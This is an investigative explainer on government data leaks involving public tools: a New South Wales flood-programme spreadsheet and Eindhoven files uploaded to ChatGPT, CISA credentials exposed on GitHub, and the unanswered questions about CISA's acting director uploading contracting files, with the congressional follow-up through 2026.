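The NSW Reconstruction Authority runs the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program, which helps people in a region that flooded badly in 2022 sell, rebuild or raise their homes. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker uploaded an Excel spreadsheet of applicants' information to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. Butcher (2026) reports from a parliamentary hearing, in *New details emerge on RA data breach*, that the worker had downloaded the file from the programme's system and used a personal ChatGPT account, which broke the state government's IT policies.

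The authority announced the breach on Monday 6 October 2025, a public holiday and 205 days after the last possible date of the upload. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported that up to 3,000 people were affected. About a week later, the authority confirmed a total of 2,031, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025). The spreadsheet had about six rows for every person affected, so the row count alone would have been a poor guide to how many people to warn.

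The file included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. It did not include bank details or passport, driver's licence or tax file numbers.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority hired forensic analysts to work out whose data was in the file. Cyber Security NSW, a state agency, searched the internet and the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. In its first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the authority said there was no evidence that any information had become public but that "this cannot be ruled out". The later version reports no evidence "at this stage" that the data is publicly available or that a third party has accessed it, and rates the risk of misuse as low.

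Those searches could find data that somebody had posted or offered for sale, but could not detect a thief who had read the spreadsheet in the worker's ChatGPT account and told no one, or an OpenAI reviewer who had opened it. The authority calls ChatGPT a "third-party AI platform", so by "third party" it presumably meant anyone other than OpenAI.

The authority does not say how or when it discovered the upload, or whether it asked OpenAI to delete the file. Most of the 205 days could have passed before anyone knew, which would reflect badly on its monitoring, or during a slow investigation, which would reflect badly on its willingness to tell people.

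The state's recovery minister, Janelle Saffin, ordered an expert review. The authority says the review is complete and found weaknesses in its governance, training and data security. It has since adopted a data breach policy, added guidance on AI to its privacy plan and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. It also limited manual downloads from core systems such as its grants software. The download limits may prove the most useful change, because they can stop a worker from exporting 12,000 rows and uploading them to a website that the blocking software has missed.

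### Staff uploads in Eindhoven

Eindhoven found many uploads. Most of the details come from *Privacy and LLMs*, a blog post by Lintermans, the co-founder of a marketing company that sells AI training. The post summarises the city's announcement and a letter to its council, so it is weaker evidence than the Australian authority's own notices. *AI in the Workplace*, an article by Westhoeve (2026) for a Dutch law firm, confirms that employees uploaded personal data to public AI tools and that the city reported a data leak.

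The city examined a sample of 30 days, from 23 September to 23 October 2025, and found many files containing personal data of residents and employees. The files included CVs, internal reports and records kept under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on care for children and families. Most came from social services. Lintermans gives no total for the files or the people in them.

Eindhoven reported the leak to the Dutch data protection regulator on 23 October, the last day of the sample. It could not determine how much its staff had uploaded before 23 September. The dates suggest that the city's systems kept only about 30 days of records, though Lintermans does not say so. If so, the records of any August upload would have been gone by the time anyone looked. CISA may also no longer have its logs from that summer.

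According to Lintermans, the missing records also meant the city could not inform affected people individually. This explains why it could not reach everyone, but not why it could not write to the people named in the files it had found.

Eindhoven asked OpenAI to delete the files. By then, the court order requiring OpenAI to keep deleted chats no longer covered new ones, so the company could probably have complied. The city also blocked ChatGPT and similar sites, tightened its monitoring and told staff to use only Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inside its secured systems. Lintermans does not report OpenAI's answer or mention any search for later misuse of the data.

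The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in *Caution* (2024) that entering personal data into a chatbot could give the company behind it unauthorised access. On that view, the company's access can itself make the upload a breach, even if nobody else sees the data, so the city did not need evidence of misuse before reporting it.

### CISA's passwords on GitHub

CISA learned of the GitHub leak in May 2026. The contractor, an employee of the Virginia company Nightwing, had copied agency files to a personal account that anyone could read. The collection, called "Private CISA", held 844 megabytes of data, including administrator credentials for three government cloud servers and usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. Experts who examined it told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the contractor had created it in November 2025 and switched off GitHub's built-in protection against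 publishing passwords.

The security company GitGuardian found the files while scanning public code. KrebsOnSecurity reported that some or all of the nine alerts Valadon accused CISA of ignoring may have reached only the contractor, because GitGuardian sends alerts to the account that published the data. On 15 May, GitGuardian asked KrebsOnSecurity for help contacting CISA. The agency responded quickly but took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys.

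CISA was still investigating when the story came out three days later, and its spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that there was "no indication" that any sensitive data had been compromised.

The passwords were sensitive and had been on a public website for about six months, so the statement makes sense only if "data" meant the information that the passwords protected. Biometric Update's *GitHub leak exposed CISA, DHS GovCloud keys, internal credentials* pointed out that the statement also left open whether anyone had used the credentials maliciously. An agency can truthfully say it has no indication of harm before it has finished, or even started, looking. In June, Grassley (2026) asked CISA whether it had evaluated the possibility of malicious use.

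CISA gave a fuller answer on 9 July, 55 days after it learned of the leak. CISA explained that its staff had:

1. taken the collection offline and saved a copy;
2. reset the credentials and removed the contractor's access;
3. used the copy and security records to work out what the contractor had exposed;
4. searched log files for signs that anyone had used the leaked credentials.

The agency concluded that the credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environments" and that the leak had exposed no customer or mission data. The first phrase is oddly worded, because a thief would use a stolen CISA password inside CISA's systems. The agency presumably meant that no outsider had logged in with the credentials.

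This is much stronger than the May statement because it describes a completed search of records that should show misuse. It still does not rule out that someone copied the files. The contractor had also published code describing how CISA builds its cloud systems, and an attacker could study that code without logging in.

CISA replaced every credential in the systems the contractor had administered, including those that had not leaked. It also restricted uploads to public code sites. Until then, nine months after the ChatGPT alerts, its users could still easily send internal files to those sites. However, programmers have better reasons to use GitHub than managers have to upload contracts to a consumer chatbot.

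In its published analysis, CISA was fairly candid about its own failings. It had no response plan for a leak through GitHub or a cloud service. Its reporting channels were so unclear that the researcher tried the contractor and a form meant for other kinds of security flaw before turning to a reporter. Valadon, who had criticised the slow response, praised the agency for publishing the analysis.

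### How much does finding nothing prove?

The New South Wales authority and CISA both looked for harm and found none, but CISA's result is more informative because its search was more likely to detect any harm that had occurred.

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that someone has misused leaked data, and that a search of the web would detect one case of misuse in five. If the search finds nothing, the chance of misuse is:

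(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

A check of complete login records might detect 95% of misuse. If that finds nothing, the chance is:

(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

The percentages are invented, and real investigators would rarely know them. But investigators could truthfully report "no evidence of misuse" after either search, even though one barely changed the odds of misuse and the other nearly ruled it out. Readers therefore need to know where the investigators looked as well as what they found.

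OpenAI would hold most of the records that could show misuse of the ChatGPT uploads, so DHS could not have carried out an investigation like CISA's GitHub investigation using government records alone.

### How the 2025 uploads compare

| | New South Wales | Eindhoven | CISA on GitHub | CISA and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What got out | One spreadsheet with data on 2,031 people | Many files on residents and staff; total unknown | 844 MB, including passwords and cloud keys | FOUO contracting documents, according to four officials; number unknown |
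| How it came to light | Not stated | The city's analysis of a 30-day sample | A security company's scan of public code | Automated sensors, according to the officials |
| Time until the public knew | 205 days from the upload | Unclear, because the earliest uploads have no known date | About six months, through a journalist | About six months, through a journalist |
| Search for harm | Forensic analysis; monitoring of the internet and dark web | None reported | Analysis of the exposed files and CISA's logs | DHS review; methods not public |
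| Request to delete | Not stated | Yes, to OpenAI | The collection went offline on the first day | Not public |
| Published conclusion | No evidence of outside access; low risk of misuse | Staff uploaded personal data; earlier volume unknown | No outside use of credentials; no customer or mission data exposed | None |
| Changes announced | Fewer downloads, blocked uploads, new policies and training | Public AI sites blocked; closer monitoring | New credentials, restricted uploads, better reporting channels | None |

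The public learned of the ChatGPT uploads after about six months, a delay that is not unusual in this small group of cases, but the lack of any official account since then is unusual. New South Wales and CISA both began with cautious statements and published more as their investigations progressed, whereas DHS has not confirmed that it reviewed Gottumukkala's uploads.

The two city and state cases are an imperfect standard for judging that silence. Both involved personal data, and the law often requires notifying a regulator or the people affected when such data is exposed. The New South Wales authority reported its breach to the state's Privacy Commissioner under a 1998 privacy law. Internal contracting files may contain little or no personal data, and DHS's FOUO rules do not require public notice.

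The GitHub leak is a fairer comparison in this respect. It involved the same agency and internal government information, and CISA said it published its analysis to help other organisations learn, not because a law required it. CISA described the leak without printing any passwords. DHS could also say how many files Gottumukkala uploaded, and whether it had asked OpenAI to delete them, without revealing a bidder's prices.

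But the GitHub leak was also easier to repair, which makes a reassuring report easier to write. Once CISA had replaced a password, every stolen copy of the old one was useless. DHS cannot replace the contents of a contract in this way, and flood victims in New South Wales cannot change their dates of birth.

The New South Wales worker and the Nightwing employee had little power over the bodies that investigated them, but Gottumukkala ran CISA, so even a factual account of the uploads would have meant the agency publicly criticising its own leader.

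These cases are public because the organisations disclosed them or a journalist found out. Any agency that assessed similar uploads and told nobody would be missing from the table. DHS's silence may be common among agencies with no legal duty to disclose, but three published cases cannot show how common.

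## What has been disclosed since the report?

Very little has come out about the uploads themselves. By early December 2026, more than ten months after Politico's story, DHS and CISA had not published the files, the alert records or the review. The agency does not appear to have publicly answered Senator Grassley's questions. More has emerged about Gottumukkala's career and about the staff who arranged his polygraph test.

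### The first reactions

Gottumukkala testified to the House Homeland Security Committee six days before the story appeared. Government Executive reported that Democrats pressed him on staff cuts, the polygraph and Costello. The uploads were not yet public at the time.

In a written statement, Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said of Gottumukkala, "At best, he's in over his head, if not unfit to lead," according to Hansen. Thompson also accused Noem of wrecking the department's credibility. He cited the polygraph as well as ChatGPT, so he was judging the acting director's wider record, and he added no facts about the files.

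CISA's spokeswoman, McCarthy, came closest to giving an official reason for the use of ChatGPT. In the statement that Hansen obtained, she said CISA was committed to using AI to modernise government and to carrying out an executive order from President Trump that encouraged it. That might explain why an agency head would want a chatbot, but not why he needed ChatGPT when DHS had built its own.

### Grassley's eight questions

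On 5 February Grassley (2026) sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers by 19 February. Grassley is a Republican, like the president, so DHS could not easily dismiss the letter as partisan.

| | What Grassley asked for | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether each of Politico's allegations is accurate | CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT with permission, but did not address the uploads |
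| 2 | His reasons for seeking access, and the records behind the approval | Only McCarthy's general remarks about AI |
| 3 | The intended and actual scope of his use, with all records | "Short-term and limited", ending in mid-July 2025 |
| 4 | Any guidance he received on that scope | "DHS controls", which CISA has not described |
| 5 | A copy and a list of every document he uploaded | Nothing |
| 6 | An unredacted copy of the review and its findings | Nothing |
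| 7 | Whether anyone had tried to contact OpenAI about removing the documents, and if not, why not | Nothing |
| 8 | Whether he had kept using public ChatGPT for official business, or planned to | CISA's date for his last use; nothing about his plans |

The few answers in the right-hand column all come from what CISA told reporters in January, before Grassley wrote.

His fifth question covers every document, whether or not it was marked FOUO. The list alone would show how many files Gottumukkala uploaded, and the copies would show whether they contained anything as sensitive as a supplier's prices.

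When Grassley asked for the review, he assumed that DHS had put it in writing. He defined "records" broadly, to include emails, calendar entries, meeting minutes and drafts, but used the word only in his questions about access, scope and guidance, not in his request for the review. If the reviewers never produced a final report, CISA could truthfully have told him that there was nothing to send, even if DHS had kept their notes.

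Whether anyone contacted OpenAI would have been the easiest question to answer in public, because the answer would reveal nothing about a contract. Even if someone had contacted the company, there would still have been some doubt about the files, because the court order on deleted chats was in force that August.

Grassley did not ask when the alerts went off, whether DHS had disciplined anyone or whether it had warned any suppliers, though his demand for all records of the "actual scope" might have produced dated logs. Senior DHS officials had led the review, but Grassley sent the letter to Gottumukkala, who was its subject and may never have received a copy of the result.

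Grassley wrote in the letter that, according to CISA, Gottumukkala had permission to use "the public version" of the tool. But in the statement Hansen quotes, McCarthy said only "ChatGPT". The claim that it was the public version comes from Politico's anonymous officials.

A letter from a committee chairman does not compel an answer. The committee would have to issue a subpoena to require one, and no source reports that it did.

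The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wanted senators to question Gottumukkala in person. In the group's *CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, J.B. Branch, who works there on technology companies' accountability, called the uploads "a fireable offense". Branch also blamed failures of procurement and governance, "not just individual judgment".

The group's press release says that Gottumukkala "was authorized to upload" the FOUO files. CISA has confirmed only that he had permission to use ChatGPT. The difference affects Branch's argument because firing Gottumukkala for the uploads would be much harder to justify if DHS had approved them.

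### The House hearing on 11 February

Gottumukkala appeared before Congress again six days after Grassley's letter. No member or witness mentioned ChatGPT, OpenAI or the uploads, according to the full transcript, CQ Congressional Transcripts' *House Appropriations Subcommittee on Homeland Security Holds Hearing on Potential DHS Shutdown* (2026).

The members did have other questions for him:

- Mark Amodei, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, gave him until 6 pm that Friday to supply CISA's reorganisation plan or explain why there was none. Gottumukkala later told another Republican, John Rutherford, that CISA had not begun any reorganisation that would affect its core functions.
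- Henry Cuellar, the senior Democrat, asked all the witnesses how many of their staff they had lent to immigration enforcement. Gottumukkala said that a "handful" had gone to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.
- Dan Newhouse and Ashley Hinson, both Republicans, asked how CISA would cope if its funding ran out. He said that it would stop scanning for weaknesses in advance, and that about 900 people would have to work without pay.

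The subject of the hearing probably explains the omission. Amodei had called five DHS agencies to describe the effects of a shutdown that might begin within days, and members had about five minutes each. Several Democrats spent most of their time on immigration enforcement, after the deaths of two US citizens in Minnesota the month before. One of them, Lauren Underwood, said she had no questions for the witnesses.

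Amodei added that members might send further questions in writing. A member may have asked about the uploads that way, and the transcript would not include it.

On another subject, Gottumukkala did change his account under direct questioning. In January he had told the Homeland Security Committee that compulsory transfers of CISA staff to other parts of DHS happened "not in my time". According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices*, he told the February hearing that there had been about 70 over the past year, and that 30 or more people had moved into CISA. The article mentions the ChatGPT uploads only as background to the scrutiny he was facing.

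### The move to DHS headquarters

DHS removed Gottumukkala from CISA late on Thursday 26 February, a week after Grassley's deadline. Nick Andersen replaced him as acting director.

A DHS official who would not be named praised Gottumukkala to Cybersecurity Dive, saying he had taken on a "bloated bureaucracy" at CISA and was "wrangling contracts to save American taxpayer dollars". If that describes his work accurately, he had an ordinary reason to handle contracting files, though not a reason to put them into public ChatGPT.

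Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* reports that a senior DHS official described his new job, director of strategic implementation, as part of Noem's "broader efforts to stop waste, fraud and abuse". The official's explanation does not include why Noem wanted someone else at CISA.

A US official told Cybersecurity Dive that Gottumukkala "didn't bring confidence to CISA at a time when CISA needed it". Thompson said he had "time and again" raised doubts about Gottumukkala's ability to lead the agency.

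None of the officials quoted in these accounts, friendly or hostile, gave the uploads as the reason for the move. Reporters at both outlets listed the uploads among the controversies of his tenure, which could easily lead readers to think that DHS had removed him over ChatGPT. Axios also notes reports that two other senior people, Costello and the acting head of personnel, Kevin Diana, had recently received new assignments, so his was not an isolated move.

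### The polygraph inquiry

During the same months, DHS also investigated the employees who had arranged Gottumukkala's polygraph test, and the outcome of that investigation did become public.

The dispute began when he asked to see intelligence from a controlled access programme, which is so sensitive that officials must show a specific need for it and pass a counterintelligence polygraph. According to a December 2025 letter to Noem from three House Democrats (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell, 2025), staff told him that earlier CISA leaders had not sought this information because their job did not require it. The lawmakers wrote that a senior official turned down his first request because there was no urgent need, and that CISA approved a second on condition that he pass the polygraph, which he failed.

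When DHS suspended the staff's clearances that August, it accused them of giving him false information.

In March 2026 five House Democrats asked for an outside investigation. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026) published, went to the inspectors general of DHS and of the intelligence agencies. It contains several claims that were new or disputed:

- Gottumukkala had failed two polygraphs, not one. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that one of the employees on leave had informed congressional staff of the second.
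- He had given the case to a newly created "provisional investigatory unit" instead of referring it to the inspectors general.
- He had a "bona fide need" for the intelligence, which is hard to square with the refusal of his first request.

The five lawmakers did not mention ChatGPT, so an inspector general who did exactly what they asked would have had little reason to examine the uploads. Their most relevant question was whether anyone had reviewed Gottumukkala's security clearance after he failed the tests. A proper clearance review could have considered how he handled sensitive documents, but nobody has said that one took place.

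Later that month, DHS closed the investigation and cleared the staff, two officials told Nextgov/FCW. The staff had spent more than seven months on leave. Nextgov/FCW puts the number of people involved at seven and MeriTalk at six, while Walkinshaw and his colleagues wrote of at least five career employees and a contractor.

DHS confirmed only that the investigation was over. The two anonymous officials said the staff had been cleared, and Thompson and Swalwell repeated this in a public statement. The department did not publish a report or explain its decision. Walkinshaw told MeriTalk that he still wanted an independent investigation into "why leadership targeted them in the first place".

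This outcome probably became public because several people badly wanted it to. The employees' careers were at stake, and members of Congress had been demanding their return since December. The Senate had also confirmed Markwayne Mullin as Noem's successor, by 54 votes to 45, at about the time the investigation closed, so officials no longer had to contradict a serving secretary.

Gottumukkala was the ChatGPT review's only reported subject, so no comparable group of people was waiting to be cleared. He would have had to confirm the uploads to announce a favourable result, and he had little reason to announce a bad one. Suppliers named in the files might have wanted to know the outcome, but they may never have heard about the review.

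### June to December 2026

Grassley returned briefly to the subject on 11 June, in a letter to Andersen about the passwords that a contractor had exposed on GitHub. He noted that he had written in February about "allegations that CISA's previous acting director may have exposed sensitive CISA information". He did not repeat any of the eight questions or say whether the agency had replied.

The senator's wording is weak evidence that he had not received a full answer, since he would have had less need to write "allegations" and "may have" if he had a list of the uploaded files. But congressional staff often keep cautious wording from one letter to the next, and CISA could have replied in confidence. Gottumukkala had also left the agency by then, so a reply might have come from him, from CISA or from DHS headquarters.

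No inspector general is known to have examined the uploads, but an inspector general can open an investigation without announcing it and may take more than a year to finish.

No documents about the uploads appear to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act. The law generally gives an agency 20 working days to decide on a request, but complicated requests often take far longer. DHS could also withhold parts of the review. The act exempts companies' confidential commercial information and legal advice, and one of Politico's sources said the department's top lawyer had helped assess the harm.

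By November, news coverage of CISA's leadership had turned to who would run the agency next. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported on 2 November that Andersen was nearing the legal limit on his time as acting director and that no nominee was in sight. Later that month, the Senate held a confirmation hearing for Michael LoSapio, an executive at the data company Palantir. Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, reported that LoSapio avoided committing himself even on the agency's basic plans.

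If the Senate confirms him, LoSapio will be the third person to lead CISA since the uploads. Noem and Costello have left DHS. Each departure makes it easier for remaining officials to treat Grassley's questions as someone else's responsibility, but the department could still answer them from its own files.
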